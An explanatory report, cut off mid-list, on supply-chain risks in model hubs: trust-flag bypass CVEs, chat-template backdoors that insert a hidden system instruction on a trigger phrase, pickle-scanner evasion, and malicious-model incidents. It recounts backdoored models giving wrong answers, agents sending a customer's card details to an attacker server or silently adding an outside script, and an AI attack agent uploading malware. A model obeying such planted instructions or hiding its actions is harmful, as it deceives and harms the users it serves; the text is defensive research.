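PyTorch Hub's `torch.hub.load` function downloads a GitHub repository and runs its `hubconf.py` file. The `trust_repo` argument can make the function prompt the user for approval before running code from an unfamiliar repository. If the caller left the argument out, PyTorch releases of that period only printed a warning and then loaded the model. When a user approves a repository, PyTorch saves the owner and repository names but not the commit, so the approval also covers later versions of the code.

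### What developers make of the flag

Siddiq and colleagues searched forums and GitHub for `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo` to learn how developers understand these trust flags, and read 612 relevant discussions. Two of them screened the posts separately and agreed only moderately on which were relevant (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a senior author settled the differences.

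Many posts treat the flag as an obstacle to getting a model to work. Some tools don't pass the flag to the loader, and some hosting services restrict repository code. An update to transformers can also break code written for an older version. Some developers edited copies of repositories, or changed the library itself, to avoid the check.

More worryingly, some developers wrongly believed that the flag only permitted the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with `revision` and assumed that setting one also covered the other. These users did not know what they were permitting. About 85 percent of the discussions were GitHub issues and pull requests, so the sample mostly reflects people who report bugs or write code for these projects, and ordinary users may well understand the flag less.

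### The case for and against

The main benefit of remote model code is speed. A research group can publish a new architecture on the day it finishes the weights, and anyone can try it with a familiar command. The group doesn't need the library's maintainers to agree that the idea is worth supporting. This matters most for unusual designs and small groups, whose models a large library might never add.

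Defenders can also argue that the flag adds little danger, because people who want a new model will run its author's code anyway. Before model hubs, they downloaded that code from a university website or GitHub and set it up by hand, and it had just as much access to their computers. Code loaded with the flag at least has a version history and a standard way to pin a version.

Critics can reply that the extra effort had some value, because people who install an unfamiliar program usually know they are doing so, while a flag in a copied command looks like another technical setting. Developers also tend to leave the flag in scripts that later load other models. The flag grants far broader permission than the task requires, since architecture code mostly does arithmetic on tensors, but Python code can also read files and use the network.

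The disagreement comes from differences in how people use the flag. A researcher who reads a new model's code and pins the commit can reasonably use it to run software from a known source. But leaving it permanently on in a program that accepts any model name lets strangers run code on the machine, and the mechanism does not distinguish between the two uses.

### Moving the code elsewhere

The simplest way to avoid remote model code is to add the architecture to the library. Maintainers then review the code once, and users receive it in an ordinary software update. The library now has several hundred built-in architectures. Merging an architecture doesn't remove the Python files from existing repositories, so users benefit only if they also drop the flag from their commands.

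The maintainers lack time for review. Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* describes the project as overwhelmed by contributions written by AI coding agents and asks first-time contributors not to use agents for now. Delays in reviewing a new architecture leave its users dependent on the model repository's code for longer.

Hugging Face was stricter with datasets, its library for loading training data. Dataset repositories could once include a Python loading script that fetched and organized the data. The library first required users to set a separate trust flag to run these scripts, then stopped supporting them in version 4.0, released in July 2025. Owners now publish the data itself in standard file formats such as Parquet, which stores tables.

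A dataset's owner can run its loading script once and upload the result, because the script produces the same data for everyone. This doesn't work as easily for models, because their code has to run on each user's own input. Developers could describe a model's calculation in a format with a fixed set of operations, such as ONNX, but researchers would find the model harder to modify. A design that needs a new operation would also still need new code.

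## Configuration files and chat templates that act as code

A repository can affect what runs on a user's machine even if the library never imports a Python file from it. Some data selects which program runs. For example, a configuration entry may name a function or another repository, which the loader then looks up and runs. Other data, such as a chat template, contains instructions for an interpreter on the user's machine, in this case a template engine. A reviewer who searches the folder for Python will miss both kinds.

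In nearly every load, the `model_type` entry selects a program, but only from options that the library's maintainers wrote. Selection becomes dangerous when an entry can point to any repository on the hub, because the uploader can then write the program that the entry selects.

### What a refusal should guarantee

Callers refuse remote model code by setting `trust_remote_code` to `False`. This protects them only if nothing in the repository can then change which code the library is able to import.

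Let *I* be the code already installed on the machine, and let *C(r)* be all the code the library could import while loading repository *r* after a refusal. The flag is sound if *C(r)* lies within *I* for every *r*, including repositories designed by an attacker. The `model_type` entry doesn't violate this condition, because it only selects code from *I*.

The property covers only part of safety. An unrestricted pickle can do harm using only functions that are already installed, so a sound trust flag wouldn't stop it. The property also doesn't cover memory bugs in a parser.

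A loader has the property only if the caller alone sets the flag's value, that value is passed to every further load that the first one starts, and the loader checks the flag before every import of downloaded code. Flaws disclosed in 2026 violated each of these conditions.

### A setting that named a repository

Version 4.50.0 of transformers, released in March 2025, added a way to fetch kernels from the hub. A kernel here is a routine that carries out one calculation and is optimised for a particular kind of chip. One such calculation is attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. Developers publish kernels as Python packages in their own repositories. When a user gives a repository's name as the attention setting, the library downloads the package and imports it.

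Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how a model's uploader could make that choice for the user. When the library read `config.json`, it handled a few entries by name and copied all the others onto its configuration object without checking their names. That object also held some internal values, including the attention setting. An uploader could therefore set the internal attention value to the name of a repository they controlled, and an ordinary `from_pretrained` call would import Python from it without asking or warning the user. Refusing remote code didn't prevent this, because the kernel loader didn't check the flag.

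The maintainers had recognized part of the danger. The library already ignored any value a downloaded file gave for the public version of the setting, and it removed the internal version when it wrote a configuration file. But it didn't remove the internal version when it read one, so a value set in an attacker's file stayed in place.

The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package. The official record lists every version before 5.3.0, but Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says older releases lack the vulnerable code. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions over 27 weeks, against about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. It argues that the need for the extra package "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", since operators of expensive GPU servers are the most likely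 to have installed it. Those operators may well be the most attractive targets, but the download counts suggest that the great majority of installations were never exposed. Pluto Security describes no real attack that used the flaw.

Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the first report. It made two changes:

- The configuration reader now skips two internal entries by name.
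- The kernel loader now requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any repository outside Hugging Face's official kernel organisation.

The first change is a denylist. Pluto Security objects that it works only if the maintainers have thought of every dangerous entry, including ones they have yet to add, and would prefer an allowlist of entries that a downloaded file may set. The second change seems more important, because it applies however a repository's name reaches the kernel loader. An uploader who found another way to pass a name to the loader could at most make it import an official kernel.

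Users were slow to get the fix. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine changes, and the public record of the flaw appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the release, the vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly downloads.

### A flag with the wrong value

LightGlue matches points between two photographs. It relies on another model to find the points, so loading LightGlue also loads that second model, with a separate trust flag. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), transformers took the value of this inner flag from the repository's `config.json`. If a caller passed `False`, the library applied it to the outer load but used the uploader's value for the inner one. The uploader also chooses the `model_type`, so the flaw could plausibly have affected people who had never heard of LightGlue.

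Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* dates the problem to version 4.53.0, which added LightGlue to the library. Version 5.5.0 fixed it, so anyone who had upgraded only to 5.3.0 for the kernel fix was still exposed.

OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) describes two files in vLLM, a program for serving language models, where the developers had hardcoded the remote-code flag to `True`. The files used this value when loading components of the NemotronVL and KimiK25 models, so an operator who had started vLLM with remote code switched off would still run Python from the model's repository. Version 0.18.0 fixed the flaw, which had affected releases since 0.10.1.

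vLLM's maintainers had already patched two similar problems, and these lines survived both patches because they were on different code paths, according to Corgea's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files*, a copy of the project's advisory. The advisory's remedy is to pass on the operator's own setting, and to stop with a clear error if a component needs remote code that the operator hasn't allowed. This has a cost, since some operators will find that a model they were using no longer loads. The developers probably wrote `True` in the first place to spare users that error.

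### A check at the wrong moment

In Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, the developers put the check at the download instead of the import. The security company Zafran reported the resulting flaws, which Infosecurity Magazine covered. A check at the download misses repository code that is already on disk or arrives by a route the developers didn't think of, while a check immediately before the import covers every route.

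The gap involving custom text-generation code in local folders, which was fixed in transformers in June 2026, had a similar cause. Hugging Face explains that the function treated any folder on the disk as trusted.

The same function saved code from the hub before asking for consent. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* confirms that the library checked for consent before running the file, so if the user refused, the Python file stayed in the cache but did not run.

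This flaw, CVE-2026-80047, therefore didn't break the property by itself. CERT/CC warns that where programs reuse a cache, a later load that the user does trust might use the file. The danger looks limited because the library keeps a separate cache folder for each repository and commit, and a trusted load of the same commit would have fetched the same file anyway. It would be greater on a system where other software treats everything in the cache as already checked. CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on 4 August and published its note on 1 September, when no patch was available. Version 5.17.0 later fixed the flaw and is the earliest release with all three of the numbered transformers fixes.

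### Consent scattered through the code

In all these cases, the developers treated consent as an ordinary argument that each piece of code has to pass to the next and each loading route has to check for itself. A refusal therefore holds only if developers never forget to pass or check the argument. Model libraries constantly add features that load something, and each one is another place where developers can forget. The kernel loader and support for models that contain other models were both such features.

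Pluto Security compares its finding with CVE-2025-32434, the TorchScript bypass of PyTorch's weights-only mode. In both cases, the safe setting worked on the code path its developers had in mind but had no effect on a related one.

A sturdier design would record the caller's decision about whether to allow downloaded code once, at the start of the load, in a place that nothing from the repository can write to. Every import of downloaded code would go through a single function that checks this record and blocks the import by default. Developers could still bypass the function by mistake, since Python offers several ways to import a file, but an automated test can search a library for these bypasses far more easily than it can confirm that a dozen function calls each pass an argument on unchanged.

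A gate of this kind inside transformers would not have caught the vLLM flaw, because vLLM was the caller and had passed `True`. Operators who want their refusal to hold even when an intermediate library passes `True` need a process-wide setting that an inner call can tighten but not loosen. PyTorch has one for pickle checkpoints, the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`.

### A dataset that ran code at Hugging Face

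Services that process uploads automatically have the same problem, with no user present to refuse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the July 2026 intrusion into its systems began with a malicious dataset. The first account listed two routes to code execution in the company's dataset processing: a loader for remote dataset code, and a template in a dataset's configuration. In a later timeline, Hugging Face described both as attacks on a single loader that took its instructions from the configuration, and said only the template ran code. The other attack used an HDF5 file that referred to outside files for its contents, which made the loader return files from the server, including passwords, access tokens and the program's own source code. The template was written in Jinja2, the language of chat templates, and rendering it ran the attacker's code on a processing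 server. From there the attacker took over the underlying machine, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

### What a chat template does

A simple chat template loops over the messages in a conversation. For each one, it writes a marker for the role (such as system, user or assistant), the message itself, and a marker for the end of the turn. After the last message, it writes the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates its reply from there. The runtime runs the template again for every reply.

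The markers differ between model families, and a model given the wrong ones does worse or fails to produce a usable answer. Many templates also need conditions. For example, a template may list tools only if the application has supplied some, or add a line that switches a reasoning mode on or off. Model developers therefore ship a small program instead of a fixed pattern with blanks to fill in.

The system message matters most for security. It usually holds the instructions of whoever deploys the model, and developers train chat models to prioritize these over what users write. Because the template produces the final text, it can add a system message that nobody in the conversation sent and that doesn't appear in the chat window.

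### Why a restricted engine isn't enough

The standard Jinja2 engine is written in Python, and a template can look up attributes of the Python objects the engine gives it. By following a chain of these attributes, a hostile template may reach functions that run operating-system commands. llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, had this flaw because it rendered the templates in downloaded models without restriction. The flaw, CVE-2024-34359, became public in May 2024, and the maintainers fixed it by restricting the engine.

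A restricted engine refuses those lookups, and the engines in C++ runtimes have no Python objects to look up, so a template can only produce text. This protects the host computer, but the text can still contain hostile instructions. Templates are meant to add text to the conversation, and the engine can't distinguish a hostile instruction from a legitimate line about tools.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, set out the attack formally. Let *T(m)* be the text that the original template produces from a conversation *m*. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase *t* and an instruction *p*, and replaces *T* with a template *T′* such that

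- *T′(m)* = *p* followed by *T(m)*, if the latest user message contains *t*
- *T′(m)* = *T(m)*, otherwise

When the trigger phrase is present, the modified template inserts the attacker's instruction as a system message ahead of the deployer's. Without the phrase, it produces the same text as the original template, so ordinary testing of the model can't reveal the change. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. The attacker doesn't change the weights and needs no access to the model's training or the victim's servers.

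*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a variant in which the altered template adds its instruction after the system prompt in every conversation. This variant should be easier to find, since anyone who prints the model's full input will see the added instruction.

Model developers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers make the smaller GGUF versions, which store each number in fewer bits, for people to run at home. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Users therefore often get their chat template from a third party, inside a multi-gigabyte binary file that few of them will open.

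### How well the added instructions work

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models answered factual questions, and the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers when the prompt contained the phrase "please answer precisely". Each model answered 500 questions under each of four conditions: the original or the altered template, with or without the phrase.

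The models averaged 89.6 percent correct with the original template and no phrase. Neither the phrase alone nor the altered template alone moved a model's score by more than 1.7 points on average. When both were present, the average fell to 14.8 percent. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. One model said that the capital of Australia was Sydney, and that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to be a doctor, when his father had wanted him to be a priest.

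| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with altered template and phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |

In both families, the larger models went wrong more often. Fogel and colleagues think this is because they follow instructions more faithfully, though they say they haven't shown a causal link. If they are right, the attack doesn't depend on a weakness that better training would remove, because the model is treating a stranger's system message the way its developers trained it to treat any system message.

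In a second experiment the template told the models to put the attacker's web address in their answers. On average they did so 90 percent of the time when told to show the address openly, 81 percent when told to hide it in a comment, and 67 percent when told to encode it. No model produced the address under the other conditions. Repeating the tests on three models in four runtimes (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang) changed the success rates by less than 5 percent on average, as one would expect if every runtime passes the same text to the model.

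The researchers also tested models connected to tools. In all four trials of a browsing agent on a mock shop, the agent sent the test customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In five trials, a programming agent added a script from an outside address to the web application it was building and didn't mention this in its explanation. These demonstrations were small, but the results were broadly similar over 3,868 runs on two standard benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can divert an agent, the attack succeeded in 61 percent of runs with Mistral-8B, 69 percent with GPT-OSS-20B and 19 percent with Qwen3-8B.

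Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower figure to its long reasoning before acting. Qwen often ran out of space, or kept reasoning about the user's task and didn't take up the planted instruction. They don't count this as a safety property, but in the runs where Qwen kept to the user's task, it arguably resisted the attack, whatever the reason.

Defences against planted instructions mostly didn't help. These instructions usually reach agents through web pages and emails, so one common defence marks outside content as data that the model shouldn't obey. A template's instruction arrives as a system message, so it isn't marked. One defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 percent on the second benchmark, but the agent then failed all of its legitimate tasks.

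### Who should check the template

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its platform, and LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download. These replies have some merit, since the template runs exactly as designed, and PyTorch and TensorFlow take the same position on their own formats. But reviewing downloads is a lot to expect of users, most of whom don't know that the file contains a program.

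A chat template is much easier to check than weights because it is readable text. A deployer can extract it from the GGUF file and compare it line by line with the original developer's published version, which immediately shows any added condition. But people also change templates for good reasons, such as adding their organisation's instructions, so many differences are harmless and someone has to read them.

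Restricting the template language further would not help much. Fogel and colleagues argue that it would break features people use, and that it is better to control who writes the template and record where it came from. They point out that deployers can also benefit from the template's position. When they combined a safety-minded template with a similar system prompt, models refused harmful requests 12.5 percent more often on average and did not refuse any harmless questions. They tested this on only one model from each family and one set of harmful prompts.

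### The malicious models of November 2026

Real attacks followed. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Düzgün scanned 3.27 million model repositories for the Malspark project in November 2026, and that 226,310 of them held GGUF files. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them and found five malicious models, all GGUF files, from two accounts. These make up about one in 45,000 of the GGUF repositories. The true share may be higher, since such a scan finds only patterns its author knows to look for.

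The account Mir2k published the two models with a Windows trojan appended to each file. The account described both as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the original model's tendency to refuse requests. The attacker had compressed the trojan in one file, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software uses to recognise a Windows program.

The attacker uploaded these files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, and only on the 26th added the instruction that made the model open every answer with the unpacking command. The trojan could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle, according to Cornelißen's summary in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). People who had downloaded a file before the 26th had the trojan on their disk, but not the template that would get them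 to run it. A careful reader would have approved the first version's template, but that review would not have covered the instruction added in the next version.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, aimed at AI agents with command-line access. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the phrase "What is", which almost any user will eventually type, triggered the fake directive. This is essentially the attack that Fogel and colleagues had tested. It works only if the model follows the directive and the agent has permission to run the command. Düzgün couldn't recover the script that agents were told to download, so nobody has reported what it did.

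A restricted template engine did not protect against either attack, because both relied on a person or an agent to run a command after the model had loaded. Safetensors would have prevented only the half of the Mir2k attack that used appended bytes. Düzgün notes that safetensors repositories carry the same kind of template in a separate file, so the half that used the template would work there too.

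Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Düzgün's headline counts the downloads as more than 2,400 victims, although the article says that downloads are not people. The number of infected computers is unknown. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. That day Cornelißen found that one of the timdedid files was still available under a different name from Ollama, a separate service for distributing models. Its hash matched that of the malicious file, and the page showed 173 downloads.

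## Scanning model hubs for malicious files

A scan labels a file, for example as "safe" or "unsafe", but doesn't change the file or limit what happens when someone loads it. The scanner usually runs on the hub's servers, before the file is loaded. If the label is wrong or the user never sees it, the file loads exactly as it would have without a scan. Weights-only loading, by contrast, runs on the user's machine and stops a forbidden call when the loader reaches it.

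Current scanners often miss calls that the loader will make and misjudge others, so a "safe" label protects users less well than a restriction does. Hubs still have good reason to scan, because a single scan can help everyone who later downloads the file, whatever software they use.

### How a pickle scanner works

Most pickle scanners examine a file without running it. They list its instructions with a tool such as Python's `pickletools`, then collect the names that the import instructions refer to. The example file that computes `len("abc")` yields one name, `__builtin__ len`. For the Llama checkpoint, the names include PyTorch's tensor-rebuilding function, a storage type and Python's ordered dictionary.

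A scanner can read a GLOBAL instruction's names directly, but for STACK_GLOBAL it has to work out what the stack will hold at that point. Liu and colleagues report that two widely used open-source scanners, picklescan and ModelScan, search back through the preceding instructions for two strings. This shortcut can fail on an unusual file.

The scanner then compares each name with its lists:

| Design | Name on the allowlist | Name on the denylist | Name on neither list |
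|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist only | – | Raises an alarm | Passes |
| Allowlist only | Passes | – | Raises an alarm |
| Both lists | Passes | Raises an alarm | Leaves the decision to the user |

A denylist seems practical because few Python functions are dangerous in themselves. An allowlist is safer but, as with weights-only loading, it is hard to cover every library with a single list. Hugging Face's version of picklescan uses both and shows users any names on neither list. Liu and colleagues argue that most users don't know enough about security to judge whether those names are safe.

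A copy of picklescan's instructions on Socket includes the scan report for a demonstration model whose pickle calls `eval`. The report lists the import and shows one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous name. The program returns status code 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some, and 2 if the scan failed.

ModelTracer, by contrast, loads the model and records the requests the model makes to the operating system, so a harmless-looking name doesn't hide a malicious action. But this takes more computing power and needs an isolated machine, and a malicious file may do nothing if it detects a test environment.

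### What Hugging Face runs and what users see

Hugging Face's documentation page *Malware Scanning* states that the company runs every file through the antivirus program ClamAV each time someone commits a change to a repository. Antivirus programs are best at recognising known malware, so they are of limited use against a new pickle. Hugging Face therefore also runs its own version of picklescan, and the hub checks and displays the list of imports in each pickle, according to its documentation.

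*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five scanners on the hub: ClamAV, picklescan, VirusTotal (which checks a file with dozens of antivirus programs), and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages describe the last two. Protect AI's Guardian looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. Code inside a weights file "is not always malicious", so JFrog's scanner parses the code it finds to reduce false alarms.

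Users see scan results as badges beside the files, and a message warns them if a scanner has marked any file in the repository as unsafe. If a file has no badge, its scan may be queued or running, or may have failed. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as "a little tag" and argues that people who download public models have little or no protection from malicious files.

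The warning doesn't block downloads, so other people can still fetch the suspicious file until the repository's owner removes it or Hugging Face disables the repository. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears safe again, but the file may remain available in an earlier commit. A program can also load the model by name with `from_pretrained` without anyone seeing the warning on the web page.

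Other hubs offer less scanning. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded test models to OpenCSG, which has a scanner, but OpenCSG didn't scan them. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models.

### Dangerous functions under harmless names

A denylist can block `eval`, but many other functions call `eval` themselves. Suppose a mathematics library has a function, `simplify_formula`, that passes the text of a formula to `eval`. Anyone who controls that text can run Python code. A malicious pickle can name only `simplify_formula`, so a scanner that looks for `eval` finds nothing. To catch such pickles, the scanner's maintainers would have to know every function like this in every library that users might have installed.

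Liu and colleagues measured this gap with an automated search of Python's standard library and three common packages, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. Installing PyTorch also installs NumPy and SymPy, so an attacker can expect to find them on most targets.

About 1,800 functions contained a dangerous call. The researchers' tool, PickleCloak, traced how data moved through each function and kept the 447 in which a caller's input could reach that call. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote a test exploit for each. The tool ran the exploit and returned any error message to the model for another attempt. This confirmed 104 exploitable functions, and the researchers found 29 more by hand.

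Of the resulting 133 functions, 68 could run arbitrary code. Most of the others could read or write files. Four did no damage themselves but gave access to other objects' methods, so they served as substitutes for a built-in function that every scanner banned.

The researchers then tested four scanners: picklescan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of picklescan, and Protect AI's online service. Protect AI's service did best but missed 89 percent of the functions. The other three missed all or nearly all of them.

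The detection rate reported for Hugging Face's scanner depends on what counts as a detection. The scanner listed imports for users to judge, which Liu and colleagues counted as a miss, while Pradhan and colleagues counted its "suspicious" label as a detection. Liu and colleagues have a good argument for the stricter count. Harmless models also import unfamiliar functions, so users get used to seeing them and stop reading the list. Even a user who reads it may not realize from its name that a function is dangerous.

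Adding the 133 functions to a denylist would block those functions, but the same method could still be used to find more. When Pradhan and colleagues tested later versions of the open-source scanners on 57 models built from functions of this kind, picklescan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none. Weights-only loading blocked all 57 because none of the functions was on its allowlist.

### When the scanner and the loader disagree

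Even with perfect lists, a scanner won't find the pickle if it can't unpack or decompress the file the way the library does. Liu and colleagues tested four scanners on the 22 routes to pickle they had found. They used an obvious payload, a direct call to the function that runs operating-system commands, so any scanner that reached the pickle should have recognised it. All four scanners missed 19 of the routes, and their coverage of the other three was sometimes only partial.

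The researchers also found nine flaws that made a scanner stop with an error on a file that the model library could load. Seven of the nine worked against all four scanners. Six of the nine arose because PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, while the scanners use the one in Python's standard library, which rejects some malformed archives that PyTorch accepts. The other three came from the scanners' own code, including a mistake in the backwards search for the names that STACK_GLOBAL uses.

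The consequences of a failed scan depend on how people treat it. If a company's script rejects a model only when picklescan returns status code 1, it will accept a model that crashes the scanner, because a crash returns code 2. On Hugging Face, such a file may have no badge. Treating every unscanned file as unsafe would be safer, but it would delay new uploads and block some harmless files.

Protect AI acknowledged some of the reports, updated its online scanner and paid the researchers $6,000. More than 40 further reports were still under review. Keras closed one route in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, regarded the route in their program as an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one route in its NeMo toolkit but put off fixing another for a year because it couldn't do so "without rendering the application unusable".

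NVIDIA's answer shows why scanner developers can't just insist that libraries stop reading old or awkward formats and must instead cover whatever the libraries still accept. A scanner built on PyTorch's own reader would open PyTorch's archives the same way PyTorch does, but it would still need separate code for Joblib, NeMo and other formats.

### Trusted names and altered code

Pradhan and colleagues looked for weaknesses in allowlists as well as denylists. An allowlist permits a name, but the code that runs depends on what the user's machine has installed under that name. In all three of their attacks, the victim must first install or download something besides the model file, usually because the model's page says to:

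- **Public package:** The pickle calls a function that can run commands, in a package that anyone can install.
- **Accompanying file:** The pickle calls a function in a Python file that the attacker distributes with the model.
- **Altered class:** The attacker's package replaces a standard Python class with a version that can run code, and the pickle calls the class by its usual name.

They added each attack to 1,000 PyTorch models from Hugging Face and compared the results with those for 3,000 harmless models. The table shows how many models each tool flagged or refused. Fickling, Trail of Bits' scanner, uses an allowlist.

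| Tool | Public package | Accompanying file | Altered class | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loading | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

Fickling caught every attack because it flagged nearly everything it scanned. The 15 names that most often caused false alarms were all on PyTorch's weights-only allowlist, so giving Fickling a better list would probably remove most of those alarms. Picklescan raised no false alarms, but the test favored it because the researchers had chosen harmless models that Hugging Face's scanners, including its version of picklescan, hadn't flagged.

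They also uploaded examples to Hugging Face, where four of the five scanners missed all three attacks. The fifth, Hugging Face's own picklescan, marked the first two as suspicious but missed the third, the altered class, because it treats that class's name as safe.

Pradhan and colleagues describe the altered class as the first attack to get past weights-only loading. This is true only in a narrow sense, because someone who installs an attacker's package has usually already given the attacker a way to run code without a model. The attack does let a criminal divide the evidence by putting the commands in the model and the means to run them in the package. The extra installation would not look routine for most popular models, because the researchers found 31 files listing packages to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

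*ShadowPickle* presents the researchers' own patches for weights-only loading and Fickling, which check whether someone has tampered with the Python installation. The researchers also advise hubs to scan the lists of packages that repositories ask users to install. They planned to notify Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits, but report no fix from any of them.

### Why most alarms can be false

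Malicious models are rare, so a scanner that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, and that a scanner detects 95 percent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Among a million files:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
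| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or 0.94 percent. In general, if *b* is the share of files that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*db / (db + f(1 − b))*.

Raising the detection rate *d* to 100 percent hardly helps, since it adds only five true alarms to a total of more than ten thousand. For half the alarms to be true, the scanner could wrongly flag at most about one harmless file in 10,500. JFrog's emphasis on reducing false alarms therefore makes sense, even if it means missing some malicious files.

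The assumed rate of malicious files is realistic, though estimates vary. Pradhan and colleagues cite MalHug, a research project that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, or 1 in 8,400. They also cite ModelTracer's survey, which found 14 among 12,793, or about 1 in 900. Even at the higher rate, fewer than one in ten of the example scanner's alarms would point to a malicious file.

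An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alarm in the example would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year. Blocking every flagged file would stop 95 malicious files but also make 9,999 harmless ones unavailable. These numbers make Hugging Face's decision to warn users look more reasonable, but users who see mostly false warnings will learn to ignore them.

A second scanner helps only if it makes different mistakes. If its error rates matched the first scanner's and its errors were independent, about 47 percent of the files that both flagged would be malicious. Scanners with similar denylists miss many of the same malicious files and raise many of the same false alarms, so the real improvement would be smaller.

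In the example, passing the scan lowers the chance that a file is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. But an attacker can upload test files, as the researchers did, and wait to publish until one passes, so the 95 percent detection rate wouldn't apply to that attacker.

### Malicious uploads from 2024 to 2026

The security company JFrog reported in 2024 that it had found more than 100 models on Hugging Face capable of running arbitrary code (The Next Web, 2026). Some malicious models from this period contained reverse shells, which make the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and accept commands from it. JFrog's figure doesn't show how many people loaded the models.

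In early 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found pickles that broke off after their malicious instructions. Python ran the instructions before the break, but picklescan couldn't process the file. The scanner and the loader read the same file differently, as in the routes that Liu and colleagues tested. The attackers also compressed the files in a different format from PyTorch's usual one. CyberScoop reports that ReversingLabs notified Hugging Face on 20 January, and that Hugging Face quickly removed the models and changed picklescan to handle broken files. This discovery was separate from JFrog's, although The Next Web treats the two as one.

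A smaller case shows how an attack can succeed without unusual techniques. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository found on 30 March 2026 that claimed to hold a Qwen2 language model. It contained no real weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The file had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, though that count doesn't show how many people loaded it. Every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or still had the file in its queue. Hugging Face removed the model.

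The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter had far more downloads and didn't rely on model loading. In late April 2026, OpenAI released the real Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that an account with a plausible name copied the model's description almost word for word and added a script called `loader.py`. On Windows, the script downloaded and ran an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other saved credentials. Users had to run the script or its accompanying batch file themselves.

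HiddenLayer identified the repository on 7 May, when it was among the most popular on the hub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled access to it. HiddenLayer's advisory, as quoted by longform.social, said the repository reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, figures that were "almost certainly artificially inflated". The attackers probably wanted to make the repository look trustworthy and push it up the hub's rankings. The download count is therefore almost useless for estimating how many people ran the script.

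Criminals used Qwen2's name again that autumn. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report published on 31 October, covers Pluto Security's discovery of a large group of imitations that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. One of the most popular contained no neural network, so a user who tried to generate text with it would have noticed something wrong, but by then the mining program could already have started.

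The uploads of 24 November 2026 combined several of these methods. JFrog traced them to ARTEX, an AI agent built for attacking computer systems, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. JFrog didn't identify the person directing it. ThreatRoundup relays that the agent's first upload, the fake Llama model, had three ways to run code:

- Python files that ran if the user permitted remote model code
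- Two malicious pickle files, one of them in PyTorch's older format
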